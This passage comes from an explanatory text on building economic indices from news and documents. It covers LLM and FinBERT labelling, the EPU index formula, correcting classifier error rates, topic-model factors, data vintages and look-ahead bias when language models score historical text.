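A simple majority vote did worse than any single model, with a kappa of −0.01. Two statistical methods did better, with Dawid–Skene reaching 0.48 and data programming 0.42. Both infer each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without using the human labels. Dawid–Skene starts with a rough guess at the correct labels and uses it to estimate how often each model wrongly answers yes or no. It then makes a new guess that gives the more reliable models more influence, and repeats until the answers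 settle. Both methods can still fail if several models make the same mistake, since they may count that agreement as evidence of reliability.

Trust then used the data programming labels to train smaller models that are cheaper to run. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, classified 73 percent of articles correctly when trained this way and 75 percent when trained on human labels. BERT classified 72 and 76 percent correctly. Avoiding months of labeling articles by hand is worth losing two to four percentage points of accuracy, at least for a first version of an index in a new country.

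Some of the numbers need checking, however. Two of the five models, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-14B, have identical results on every measure, which is very unlikely for models of different sizes. Trust chose data programming over Dawid–Skene because its F1 was higher, at 71 percent against 49. But Dawid–Skene's F1 of 49 percent is inconsistent with its accuracy of 75 percent and its kappa. It is almost exactly two thirds of the F1 that those figures imply, as if the average had included an empty third category. If so, Trust trained the smaller models on the worse set of labels.

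### Sentiment against 444 human raters

The European Central Bank published a similar comparison for tone in September 2026. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring sentiment news with transformer-based language models*, used FinBERT to score 143,755 financial news articles from 2025 and compared the results with those of two word-list methods. Word lists have trouble with phrases such as "lower inflation" and "lower growth", because only the first is usually good news.

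FinBERT can't read a long article at once, so Mavillonio and colleagues had it label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The average article had about 49 sentences, with 6.4 positive, 5.1 negative and the rest neutral. Their basic score subtracts the number of negative sentences from the number of positive ones and divides by the total, which gives about 0.03 for an article with these averages. Another version divides by only the positive and negative sentences and gives 0.11. The choice matters most for long, mostly factual articles, where a few sentences can produce an extreme score if the neutral ones are left out.

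For the comparison, 444 paid participants rated 588 of the articles. FinBERT's scores agreed with the participants' consensus more closely than the word lists' scores did, and distinguished positive, neutral and negative articles much better.

This is good evidence that FinBERT captures what ordinary readers see in an article, but the payment scheme may have influenced the ratings. Participants earned more if their rating was within one point of the eventual consensus, which discourages careless answers but also rewards guessing what others will say. The safest guess is a rating near the middle of the scale. The articles also cover only one year, too short a period to test whether the better scores improve GDP forecasts.

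### Prompts, model versions and calibration

Small changes in a prompt can change which articles count. Under Trust's instructions, an article counts only if it "explicitly connects" economic uncertainty with government policy. The instructions for the AI-GPR index allow whatever an article "states or strongly implies". The opinion piece about AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile, which divided the human coders, never called the decision uncertain. A model should reject it under the first wording but might accept it under the second. An instruction to rate "sentiment" is even vaguer, since the word could mean the writer's mood, the writer's opinion or the likely effect on the market.

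A sensible check is to word the instructions in several ways, run each version on the same few hundred articles, and see whether the results differ more in some years than in others. If the researcher then picks the version that agrees best with human coders, they have to measure its accuracy on a new set of labelled articles, because they chose it for its fit to the first set.

Commercial models have the added problem that their developers can change or withdraw them. When Iacoviello and Tong ran GPT-4o-mini a second time, it gave 98 percent of articles the same score. They also tried three other OpenAI models on their 1,050 test articles, and those scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with the originals. They conclude from these correlations that the choice of model hardly matters.

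Correlations don't reveal a change in level, though. GPT-4o scored 26 percent of the articles above zero and GPT-5 scored 33 percent. If a researcher had to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mid-series, the number of articles counted would jump by about a quarter without any change in the news. At $450, rescoring the whole archive with the new model is the cleanest solution. Where that costs too much, the researcher can score a year or more with both models and adjust for the difference. Models that researchers can download and store, such as Longformer and Llama, avoid the problem.

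Scores can also be poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, coders would accept about 70 percent of the articles that score 0.7. A model that is calibrated on its training sample will usually lose this property in a corpus where relevant articles are rarer. If the rate of relevant articles is $\pi$ in the training sample and $\pi'$ in the new corpus, the corrected score $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

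About 44 percent of Hartley's training articles were relevant. If only 1 percent are relevant in the new corpus, a score of 0.74 corresponds to a real probability of about 3.5 percent. The formula assumes that relevant and irrelevant articles each look the same in the training sample and the new corpus, which is doubtful when the training sample contains no sport or crime. It also requires an estimate of $\pi'$, so coders have to label a random sample from the new corpus.

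Scores can also shift in the other direction. Hartley applied the fine-tuned Llama model to 132,869 articles in five languages from Voice of America, the US-funded broadcaster, to build an index for Africa. The strict threshold chosen on American newspapers selected only 21 articles, too few for a monthly series, so Hartley used a looser threshold.

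## Turning classified documents into an index

Once a classifier has sorted the articles, a researcher has to combine thousands of yes-or-no labels into one number a month, even though the newspapers differ in size and reporting practices. Baker and colleagues do this for the EPU index in five steps, and many later indices use the same procedure.

### The EPU formula

1. For each newspaper $i$ and month $t$, divide the number of selected articles by the number of all articles. This gives the share $X_{it}$.
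2. Divide each paper's share by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ (a measure of how widely it swings) over a base period: $Y_{it} = X_{it}/\sigma_i$.
3. Average across the $N$ papers: $Z_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Y_{it}$.
4. Find $M$, the mean of $Z_t$ over the base period.
5. Rescale so that this mean becomes 100:

$$\text{EPU}_t = 100 \times \frac{Z_t}{M}$$

Here is the calculation for two invented papers, with a base period of four months:

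| Month | Paper A | Paper B | A ÷ 0.1 | B ÷ 0.2 | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base months 1 and 3 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 82 |
| Base months 2 and 4 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 118 |
| New month | 0.9% | 1.6% | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 155 |

The standard deviations are 0.1 points for paper A and 0.2 for paper B. The base-period mean of the averages is 5.5, so the new month scores 100 × 8.5 / 5.5, or about 155.

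If paper B is missing from the archive in the new month, the average is A's 9, and if the researcher leaves the base at 5.5, the index comes to 164. That figure compares one paper's coverage with the past average of two. Measured against A's own past average of 5, the index would be 180. Even in a quiet month, when A's coverage is at its past average, the index would fall from 100 to 91 just because B is missing.

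### What each step does

Dividing the count by the total number of articles corrects for newspapers that grow or shrink, but it also lets unrelated news move the index. If a paper prints 20 percent more articles during the Olympics, and the extra articles are all about sport, the share of its articles that count toward the index falls by a sixth.

A narrower denominator avoids this but changes the meaning of the index. The *monetary policy uncertainty index* divides the number of articles about uncertain monetary policy by the number that mention the Federal Reserve. Suppose a newspaper prints 10,000 articles a month, of which 200 mention the Fed and 20 of those are about uncertain monetary policy. If both numbers double in a crisis, uncertainty coverage rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent of all articles but stays at 10 percent of Fed articles. The share of all articles measures how much readers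 see about uncertain monetary policy, while the share of Fed articles measures how uncertain the Fed coverage is. A forecaster who thinks uncertainty affects the economy through what people read should probably prefer the share of all articles.

The base period has two separate jobs. In steps 4 and 5 it only sets the scale, so changing it multiplies the whole series by a constant and leaves a linear forecast unchanged. In step 2 it also sets how much each paper counts, because a paper that was steady during the base period gets a small $\sigma_i$ and therefore a large influence later. Baker and colleagues use 1985 to 2009 for both. (A base period that includes later data causes problems in tests of past forecasts.)

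The choice of base also makes levels hard to compare. The World Bank's index for Pacific countries is scaled to average 100 over 2016 to 2021, which includes the first two years of the pandemic. If those two years were unusually uncertain, a reading of 100 already indicates high uncertainty.

Step 3 gives every paper the same weight, which is sensible when all the papers are large. But in a paper with only 20 articles a month, a single extra match raises the share of matching articles by five percentage points, so the World Bank also publishes a version that weights papers by their number of articles. That version is less volatile, but its weights change every month. If paper A in the example grew from half of all articles to three quarters, the index in an ordinary month would fall from 100 to 95 with no change in what either paper wrote about.

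Even with equal weights, the same percentage increase in coverage can also move the index by different amounts. Doubling A's usual coverage adds 45 points and doubling B's adds 55, because B's coverage varied less relative to its average.

Averaging several newspapers removes a lot of noise. Keith and colleagues applied the keyword rule to the New York Times alone, and for 1990 to 2006 the resulting index had a correlation of only 0.68 with the official ten-newspaper index. The official index also followed the VIX more closely, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for the Times-only index.

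### What an index value of 200 means

A value of 200 means that scaled coverage is twice its base-period average. Uncertainty itself may not have doubled, since nobody knows how many extra articles a given rise in uncertainty produces. Coverage also need not have doubled at every newspaper. In the example, the index reaches 200 if both papers print twice their usual share, but also if A prints 1.6 percent, more than three times its usual share, while B stays at its average of 1.2 percent.

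The US index published by Baker and colleagues rose from 289.9 in December 2025 to 386.6 in January 2026. By January, coverage was nearly four times its 1985 to 2009 average. A forecaster who uses the raw index treats this 97-point rise like a rise from 50 to 147. If the forecaster takes logarithms first, it is equivalent to a rise from 100 to 133. Logarithms seem the better choice when coverage has stayed far above its old range, but that is a judgement about how newspapers and readers behave, and the data may not settle it.

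### How classification errors distort a share

If $p$ is the true share of relevant articles, $r$ the classifier's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the measured share $m$ is

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If 1 percent of articles are relevant in the first month, a classifier with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent selects 0.8 percent of all articles correctly and 1.98 percent by mistake, for a total of 2.78 percent. If the true share later doubles to 2 percent, the measured share rises only to 3.56 percent. An index set to 100 in the first month therefore rises to 128 instead of 200.

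The true share rose by 1 point and the measured share by 0.78 points, which is $r - f$ times the true change. Yeste and Rosso (2026) explain in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* that if the error rates are the same in two groups of documents, such as two months of an index, the measured difference between them is $r - f$ times the true difference.

This matters little in a linear forecasting equation if $r$ and $f$ never change, because the measured share is then a linear function of the true one and the coefficient $\gamma$ becomes larger to compensate. It does distort an equation that uses the logarithm of the share, because a doubling of the true share is measured as a rise of 28 percent.

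False positives also add random noise that rescaling cannot remove. In a month with 5,000 articles, a perfect classifier would find 50 relevant ones, with a typical random error of about 7, and would find 50 more if the number of relevant articles doubled. The imperfect classifier selects 139, with a typical error of about 12, and the same doubling adds only 39. The rise is about seven times the noise with the perfect classifier and about three times with the imperfect one.

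### Correcting the share, and when that fails

Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

For the second month, (3.56 − 2) / (80 − 2) recovers the true 2 percent. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) points out that it works only if the error rates are right for the documents in question. Small errors in the false positive rate, $f$, distort the result most. Suppose the true share stays at 1 percent but the false positive rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, perhaps because journalists have started using "uncertainty" more loosely. The measured share rises to 3.77 percent, and because the correction still uses a false positive rate of 2 percent, the corrected index rises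 from 1 to 2.3 percent.

Even a constant false positive rate is hard to measure precisely enough to correct the share of articles classified as relevant. If coders check 1,000 irrelevant articles and find 20 false positives, they could easily have found 16 or 24 by chance. With a measured share of 2.78 percent, the corrected share could be anything from about 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face this problem daily at Pinterest, where they estimate how many views go to posts that break a given rule. If such posts get 0.1 percent of views, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half the detections wrong. They normally report the measured share uncorrected and apply the formula once $f$ exceeds about a tenth of that share. In the example above, $f$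 is 72 percent of it. They also estimate the error rates on random subsamples of the data they are measuring, which is the safest way to keep the rates up to date.

The formula can also give estimates below 0 or above 100 percent, which Schumacher and colleagues set to 0 and 100 percent. A negative estimate, however, usually means that the error rates come from the wrong documents. In the EPU audit, for example, the keyword rule had a recall of 69 percent and a false positive rate of about 29 percent on articles from 2007 to 2012 that had all been pre-screened for economy and uncertainty words. The rule selects only about 0.24 percent of all newspaper articles, so applying these rates to a whole newspaper gives a corrected share of −72 percent.

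The rates do make sense within the pre-screened articles. The rule selects about 47 percent of them, and the corrected share is (47 − 29) / (69 − 29), or 45 percent, close to the 42 percent of yes labels in the audit data. For rare subjects, *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies and harm to fetuses in police crash reports, recommends correcting the count within the reports that pass a first screen, separately estimating how many cases the screen missed, and adding the two. Nobody has measured how many relevant articles the first screen misses for the EPU index.

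Correction is harder when a classifier's error rates differ between the groups being compared. Yeste and Rosso trained a classifier to find appeals to human values, such as security or achievement, in sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Among sentences that did not appeal to a value called "universalism: concern", it wrongly flagged 8.1 percent of those from manifestos but only 2.8 percent of those from news articles. The true difference between manifestos and news was 10.2 percentage points, but the correction, which assumes equal error rates, put it at 30.4. Across all 19 values, corrections of this kind inflated the differences by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. Simple counts with well-chosen thresholds were about right, because two errors happened to cancel.

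Something similar could happen in an economic crisis. Borderline articles multiply along with relevant ones, so the false positive rate rises with the true share of relevant articles, and a correction based on error rates from calm years exaggerates the spike.

Measuring the error rates separately for each group removed the average bias in Yeste and Rosso's test but made the estimates very noisy. It worked better to have coders label some documents from each group and add the classifier's average error on them to its estimate:

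$$\hat{p}_g = m_g + \text{average of (coder's label} - \text{classifier's output) in group } g$$

With calibrated scores and about 58 labelled documents for each of nine languages, this method detected 86 percent of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49 percent for simple counts. With about six documents per language, it did worse than counting. An index builder would apply the method to years or decades instead of languages, and would need many more labels, since 58 random newspaper articles will often include no relevant ones. Coders should therefore read a larger fraction of the articles the classifier selects than of the ones it rejects, and the researcher should weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

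### Thresholds and averaged scores

When a classifier gives each article a score between 0 and 1, the researcher can either count the articles above a threshold or average the scores. With averaging, an article with a score of 0.3 counts as three tenths of an article.

The best threshold for labelling single documents may be a poor one for counting them. In Yeste and Rosso's test, the usual threshold of 0.5 undercounted mentions of values by 39 percent, while thresholds tuned for the best F1 overcounted them by 28 percent. Choosing thresholds so that the classifier gave positive labels as often as the coders did on a labelled sample brought the total within 1 percent.

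Hartley tried three thresholds for the Longformer model. A threshold of 0.45 maximised $r - f$, the factor by which differences shrink. A threshold of 0.40 came closest to a recall of 85 percent, and 0.74 came closest to a precision of 85 percent. On newspapers from 1900 to 1950, the three thresholds selected 5.8, 6.8 and 1.7 million articles, respectively.

When relevant articles are rare, a stricter threshold than the one that maximises $r - f$ can produce a better index. Suppose the stricter threshold cuts recall from 80 to 50 percent and the false positive rate from 2 to 0.2 percent. When the true share of relevant articles doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the measured share rises by 71 percent, from 0.70 to 1.20 percent, compared with a rise of 28 percent under the looser threshold. The rise is also larger relative to the random noise. However, Hartley's results on share prices suggest that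 a strict threshold may remove a particular kind of relevant article, such as those about war, along with the false positives.

Averaging scores keeps information about borderline articles, and in Hartley's small held-out sample it tracked the coders slightly better than counting. On a whole newspaper archive it can fail badly. Imagine a million articles, of which 2,000 are relevant and score 0.8 on average, while the other 998,000 score 0.03:

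| | Sum of scores |
|---|---|
| 2,000 relevant articles | 1,600 |
| 998,000 irrelevant articles | 29,940 |
| Total | 31,540 |
| Added if relevant articles double | 1,540 |
| Added if irrelevant articles score 0.035 | 4,990 |

A doubling of relevant coverage raises the total by only 5 percent. A tiny drift in the scores of irrelevant articles, from poorer scans or a new sports section, has three times the effect. The earlier equation applies here, with the average score of relevant articles in place of $r$ and that of irrelevant ones in place of $f$. Hartley applied the different methods to 28.4 million articles from 1850 to 1870, found that the resulting series diverged markedly, and recommends thresholds for large archives. The same problem helps explain why, with Keith and colleagues' trained model, averaging scores produced an estimated share of relevant articles about twice as high as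 counting did.

Calibrating the scores helps correct an index's average level, but not necessarily its movements. After calibration, Yeste and Rosso's averages gave the right total for the whole collection, but the estimated differences between manifestos and news were only 66 percent of their true size, and those between languages only 37 percent. An index built this way could have the right average over thirty years and still understate every peak.

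### Tone and intensity

A count gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page analysis. Scoring each document for intensity avoids this, and summing the scores is much safer if irrelevant documents get exactly zero, as the AI-GPR index's instructions require.

The position of a passage can also indicate intensity. Companies generally list the risks in their annual reports in order of importance, so Baker and colleagues measured how far into the risk section the first policy risk appears. The average fell from 25.2 percent of the way through in fiscal year 2005 to 17.0 percent in 2013. Unlike a count of sentences, this measure doesn't rise just because companies add more policy risks at the end of the list.

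Tone indices usually use the net balance of positive and negative text. This balance doesn't reflect the amount of coverage, so a day with one cheerful and one gloomy article scores zero, as does a day with fifty of each. The EPU scaling doesn't suit a balance, which can be negative and may average close to zero. If the base-period mean is 0.0025, a month with a balance of 0.02 would score 800. Researchers instead subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above average.

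### Topic shares

All these methods start with a construct the researcher has chosen. A topic model instead groups words that tend to occur together, and the researcher decides afterwards what the groups mean. Thorsrud (2016), in *Words are the new numbers*, applied a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation to 459,745 articles published between 1988 and 2014 in the Norwegian business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv. The model represents a topic as a list of words with probabilities, and an article as a mixture of topics, for example 70 percent oil production and 30 percent monetary policy. Thorsrud chose 80 topics and named them based on their most important words.

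Thorsrud turned them into daily series in three steps:

1. Calculate each topic's share of the day's newspaper. The 80 shares add up to 1.
2. Find the article that best matches each topic that day, and multiply the topic's share by that article's net balance of positive and negative words.
3. Average each series over the previous 60 days, then remove its trend and put all the series on a common scale.

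Because the shares add up to 1, a surge in articles about one subject lowers the shares of all the others, even if the newspaper prints as many articles about them as before. The second step is more fragile because a single article sets the tone for a whole topic, so the monetary policy series can switch from positive to negative overnight while its share stays the same. The word list is also short, with 40 positive and 39 negative words translated from the Harvard dictionary, which had worked poorly on American company reports. The 60-day average smooths out much of this noise, but it takes 30 days to reflect half of a sudden and lasting change in the news.

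### One factor from many series

Eighty topic series are too many for most forecasting equations, particularly when GDP provides only four observations a year. One solution is to extract a common factor, a single series that captures what the others share. The simplest version is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the series that accounts for as much of their total variation as possible. The average in the EPU formula is similar. For two newspapers whose scaled series are positively correlated, the first principal component weights both equally, as step 3 does. With more newspapers, the component gives more weight to those that move with the rest.

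In Thorsrud's data, the first principal component explained about 12 percent of the variation in all 80 topics. That is low, but unrelated topics would give little more than 1 percent. Using only the 20 topics most correlated with GDP raised the figure to 27 percent. Both components followed the broad Norwegian business cycle surprisingly well, except in the early and late years, but they missed the shorter swings in output.

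A principal component finds whatever the series have in common, which may have nothing to do with the variable a forecaster wants to predict. Thorsrud's main index therefore uses a dynamic factor model, which assumes that an unobserved daily state of the economy $a_t$ drives both GDP and the news topics. In simplified form, each series $i$ follows

$$y_{it} = \lambda_{it}\, a_t + e_{it}$$

where the loading $\lambda_{it}$ measures how strongly the series reflects the economy on that day and $e_{it}$ is everything else. GDP growth enters only once a quarter, while the topics fill in the days between. The loadings can change over time, and the model sets them to zero when they are small, so a topic can matter in a banking crisis and drop out afterwards.

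Thorsrud can then break down each movement of the index into contributions from individual topics, such as the stock market or fiscal policy, which a single keyword count doesn't allow. But GDP helps determine the index, so part of any correlation between the two exists by construction.

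## Establishing what was known at each date

Thorsrud derived the 80 news topics from articles published between 1988 and 2014, so the series' value for a day in 1995 depends partly on articles written up to 19 years later. Nobody could have computed that value in 1995. This error, called look-ahead bias, makes forecasts tested on past data look better than live ones will be. It can come from the documents, the way the researcher builds the index, or a language model trained on later text.

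### Four dates for every index value

Every index value has four dates: the period the text describes, the day the text was written, the day readers could get it, and the day the index value became available. The table shows the usual pattern of these dates for four sources.

| Source | Period described | Written | Published | Index value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper index | Mostly the past few days, plus expectations | Every day | Within about a day | From the next day to several months later |
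| Beige Book | The six or seven weeks since the last one | Contacts report until about nine days before publication | Two weeks before each policy meeting | Once somebody scores it |
| Federal Reserve minutes | The meeting, and the economy as officials saw it then | In the weeks after the meeting | Three weeks after the meeting | Once somebody scores them |
| Federal Reserve staff forecasts | The current quarter and the next few years | About a week before the meeting | About five years later | After that |

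Monthly columns hide these gaps. The Beige Book of 4 March 2026 covers roughly mid-January to late February, so a researcher who files it under March treats old conditions as current. The minutes of the meeting on 27 and 28 January came out on 18 February. If they are filed under January, a forecast dated 31 January uses information that outsiders didn't have for another 18 days. Until late 2004 the delay was longer, because the Fed published minutes only after the following meeting.

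The Fed staff's forecasts are the extreme case, because outsiders could not read the March 2009 forecast until early 2015. If a study finds useful information in the tone of these documents, Fed officials could have used that information at the time, but outside forecasters could not.

The fourth date matters less if the forecaster can compute the index. Although the EPU index did not exist in early 2008, a researcher can test whether counting the newspaper articles available then would have improved a forecast that year. The researcher should not describe the result as a published index's forecasting record.

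### Revisions to the EPU index

The published index changes even though newspapers don't rewrite old issues. In late 2025 and early 2026, its monthly value first appeared before the month was over. Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States (USEPUINDXM)* listed December 2025 at 200.9 on 29 December and at 205.3 by the end of March 2026.

The first quarter of 2026 changed more:

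| Month | As of 31 March | As of 6 May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 253.7 | 265.5 | +11.8 |
| February | 255.4 | 267.2 | +11.8 |
| March | 260.1 | 267.5 | +7.4 |

The January and February values changed by the same amount, to the last published decimal place. This headline series combines newspaper coverage with a measure of federal tax provisions that are about to expire and with disagreement among professional forecasters. The last two stay constant for at least a quarter at a time, so the most likely cause is an update to one of them, which would change both months equally. Late newspaper articles could hardly be the cause, because they would have changed each month by a different amount. If March received the same 11.8 points, its newspaper component must have fallen by about 4.4 points, perhaps because the first value left out the month's last articles.

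A forecaster who wants only the text should use the separate news-based series. Either way, a test of past forecasts needs vintages, meaning the series as it stood on each date. ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stores them. The St. Louis Fed's *Economic Policy Uncertainty* page lists these, among hundreds of others:

| Series | Oldest stored version | Example of timing in 2026 |
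|---|---|---|
| US headline index, monthly | 3 June 2013 | March value online on 31 March |
| US index, daily | 27 March 2014 | 11 May value online on 12 May |
| US news-based index, monthly | 9 October 2019 | January value online on 30 January |
| US trade policy category, monthly | 9 October 2019 | Latest month on 4 May was March |
| Global index, monthly | 9 October 2019 | Latest month on 6 March was November 2025 |

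The delays vary. According to Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Global Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, the July 2026 value of the global index was available by 10 August. Assuming a fixed ten-day delay would have been accurate that month but off by more than three months in March.

An index can also gain observations for earlier years long afterwards. ALFRED's global series of the World Uncertainty Index went back only to 1996 until 30 April 2020, when a new release extended it to 1960. Anyone testing a forecast dated 2019 on the published series would have to leave out the 36 added years.

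Stored vintages show which values were online at each date, but the headline index has them only since 2013, a period with one US recession, in 2020. For earlier years, researchers have to approximate what was known, as Xu and Rogers did when they rebuilt uncertainty measures from the data available at the time.

### Hindsight in a series that looks unrevised

Even a series that is never revised can contain information from after the dates it covers. Baker and colleagues chose their six policy words using articles from 1985 to 2012, so a forecast test dated 1995 that uses those words relies partly on later articles. The distortion is probably small, because they chose the words to match coders' labels and not to predict output. It would have been much larger if they had kept the words that best tracked GDP, much as Google selected the 45 search terms that best tracked flu.

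The coders also had hindsight. A student reading an article from October 1929 knows that the Depression followed, and might see uncertainty in a sentence that readers at the time found reassuring.

A base period that ends after the forecast date can have the subtler effect of changing a newspaper's influence on the index. Baker and colleagues divide each newspaper's share of matching articles by its standard deviation over 1985 to 2009. Suppose that one newspaper's standard deviation is 0.1 points up to 2007 but 0.3 over the full base period, because its share swings widely in the financial crisis. A rise of 0.3 points in its share in early 2008 then adds 1 to its scaled series, whereas it would have added 3 with the data available at the time. Using the full base period therefore gives the newspaper a third of the influence it would have had in a real forecast.

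The World Bank's index for the Pacific has the same weakness, because it uses each newspaper's standard deviation over 2016 to 2021. For a forecast dated 2018, a researcher should recompute it with data up to that date.

Archives also change over time. A database may add back issues, lose the licence for a newspaper or remove duplicates, so a search today for articles from March 2008 can return a different number from the same search run in April 2008. Researchers can detect this only if somebody saved the earlier counts. Forecasters using an index live can best protect against this by storing its numerator and denominator each time they compute it.

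Topic models cause the most trouble. A model fitted to articles up to 2014 may create a topic around the vocabulary of the 2008 banking crisis and then assign articles from 1995 to it. Picking the 20 topics most correlated with GDP over the whole period makes the problem worse, because the selection uses the outcomes the researcher wants to forecast. Removing a trend estimated from the full sample also uses later data.

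Refitting the topics at each forecast date keeps later articles from influencing them, but topic 12 in one run may be unrelated to topic 12 in the next. Researchers can match topics across runs by comparing their most probable words. A simpler solution is to fit the topics once on an early period, such as 1988 to 1998, assign new articles to those topics, and test forecasts only on later years. The model then has no topics for subjects that first appear after 1998, which a forecaster that year couldn't have known about either.

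### Look-ahead bias in language models

A language model learns from text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. When a model with a 2025 cutoff scores an article from early 2008, it has already processed thousands of accounts of the crisis that followed. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might call it optimistic, while one that has learned about 2008 might call it negative, even though the article itself contains no later information.

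Suppose a newspaper archive has 10,000 articles for one month in 2007, of which 1,000 are about housing. A model without hindsight marks 300 of the housing articles as negative, and one with hindsight marks 500. Hindsight therefore raises that month's share of negative articles by two percentage points. Because the recession didn't begin until December, months later, a backtest counts the increase as an early warning, but the model can't give the same warning before the next recession because it won't have hindsight about it.

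The simplest way to check for the problem is to ask a model for past data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-4o whose training data end in October 2023, giving it only the name of a variable and a date. In a separate test, they gave it each day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal, about nine at a time, without the date.

| Item recalled | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
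|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Year of the headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47.0% correct | 7.9% correct |

Removing the date from an article therefore does little good, at least for prominent news. Instructing the model to ignore later events doesn't help much either. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010, it correctly identified whether GDP growth exceeded 2.5 percent in 97.6 percent of quarters before that date and 98.0 percent after it. After the model's real training cutoff, it was right in 40 percent of quarters. That last figure comes from at most six quarters, too few to measure the model's true skill, but a forecaster who didn't already know the outcomes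 would not be right 98 percent of the time.

Recall is less complete for other models and variables. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled unemployment and inflation well but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP. When they asked for GDP growth as first published, a mixture of about two thirds first estimate and one third revised figure best described the answers. A model asked to forecast as if it were 2005 may therefore draw on later revisions without reproducing any single official number.

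Crane and colleagues also tested the fourth date, the day a figure becomes available. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, they asked the model ten times which month's data were the latest for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2 percent of days, most answers for at least one indicator named a month whose data had not yet been released. No single indicator had this error on more than 7 percent of days, but the errors fell on different days. For example, the model dated the December 2014 employment report to 2 January, a normal release date, but it came out on 9 January. Telling the model to be less cautious reduced the number of outdated answers for construction spending but made premature answers for consumer prices more common.

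### Masking and fake dates

Balke and Petersen whited out the years before they scored old Beige Books. Researchers try the same with language models by masking names, dates and numbers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked all three in the opening statements of earnings calls, but GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft and in more than 85 percent of calls by each of the seven largest technology companies they tested. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93.2 percent of the time. It also recognised an early 2018 call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, probably from details such as a change in tax law and a large order held up for shipment.

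These companies get far more coverage than most, so the rates would be lower for a randomly chosen firm. But a debt ceiling dispute also gets heavy coverage, so a national newspaper story about one is closer to Apple's case than to a small manufacturer's. Masking the story thoroughly enough to hide the year would also remove much of what the classifier needs, such as the name of the policy.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a check that requires no masking. They gave a model an interest rate of 3.0 percent, GDP growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent, said the date was May 2005, and asked for the interest rate a year later. Then they presented the same figures as data for early 2030. Both prompts told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures provided. A model that followed this instruction should give the same range of answers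 to both prompts, because neither date adds anything it is allowed to use.

Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this test for interest rates, inflation and GDP at 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. None of the three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, passed. A model could also fail because it associates 2030 with something unusual. To check this, they let the models use knowledge up to August 2025 and compared forecasts for various dates up to 2035. These forecasts differed much less, which makes look-ahead bias the more likely explanation.

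Their paper raises another problem, which remains even if a model follows instructions to ignore later information. When a model forecasts from a date in 2005, its training data include a great deal of text about policy debates and economic conditions up to that date. When the same model makes a live forecast a year after its training ended, it has no such text for the most recent year. Its accuracy on past dates would therefore overstate its accuracy on future ones.

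### How much does the bias matter for an index?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues distinguish tasks whose correct answer later events can't change, such as extracting a company's name, from tasks that involve judgement, where hindsight can affect the result. They put measuring sentiment, risk and uncertainty in the second group. That includes nearly every text-derived index in economics, but the exposure to hindsight must vary. Deciding whether an article says that Congress might change a tax is close to extraction. The AI-GPR index requires a score for how serious a risk is, which leaves more room for hindsight. For an article from late July 1990 about Iraqi troops near Kuwait, a model trained only on earlier text might give a score of 0.5, while one whose training text covers the invasion a few days later might give 0.8.

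The direct evidence is more reassuring than the recall tests. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) compares models trained only on text up to successive dates with ordinary ones, and finds only modest look-ahead bias when they use financial news to predict share returns. This finding may not carry over to an index meant to predict GDP, because a model can memorise a few well-known recessions, such as that of 2008, much more easily than the next return of every company mentioned in a headline.

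*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison across 14 stock markets, for models trained on financial time series instead of text. Including later training data materially changed the forecasts of models trained on US data, but had more mixed effects on prediction for models trained on global data.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a way to measure the bias in a particular application. The researcher gives the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and uses the probabilities of its answers to estimate its recall. If the model's forecasts are more accurate where recall is higher, memory is probably contributing. With Llama 3.3, whose training data end in December 2023, the link between recall and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the later sample. Recall fell sharply in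 the first year after the cutoff.

The period after the cutoff is usually short, which makes it hard to compare success rates before and after. With 17 monthly forecasts of whether a variable will rise or fall, chance alone gives a typical error of 12 percentage points in the success rate, so a fall from 70 to 55 percent could easily be luck. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore recommend making the later period the main test if it is long enough, and not presenting it as a minor check if it isn't.

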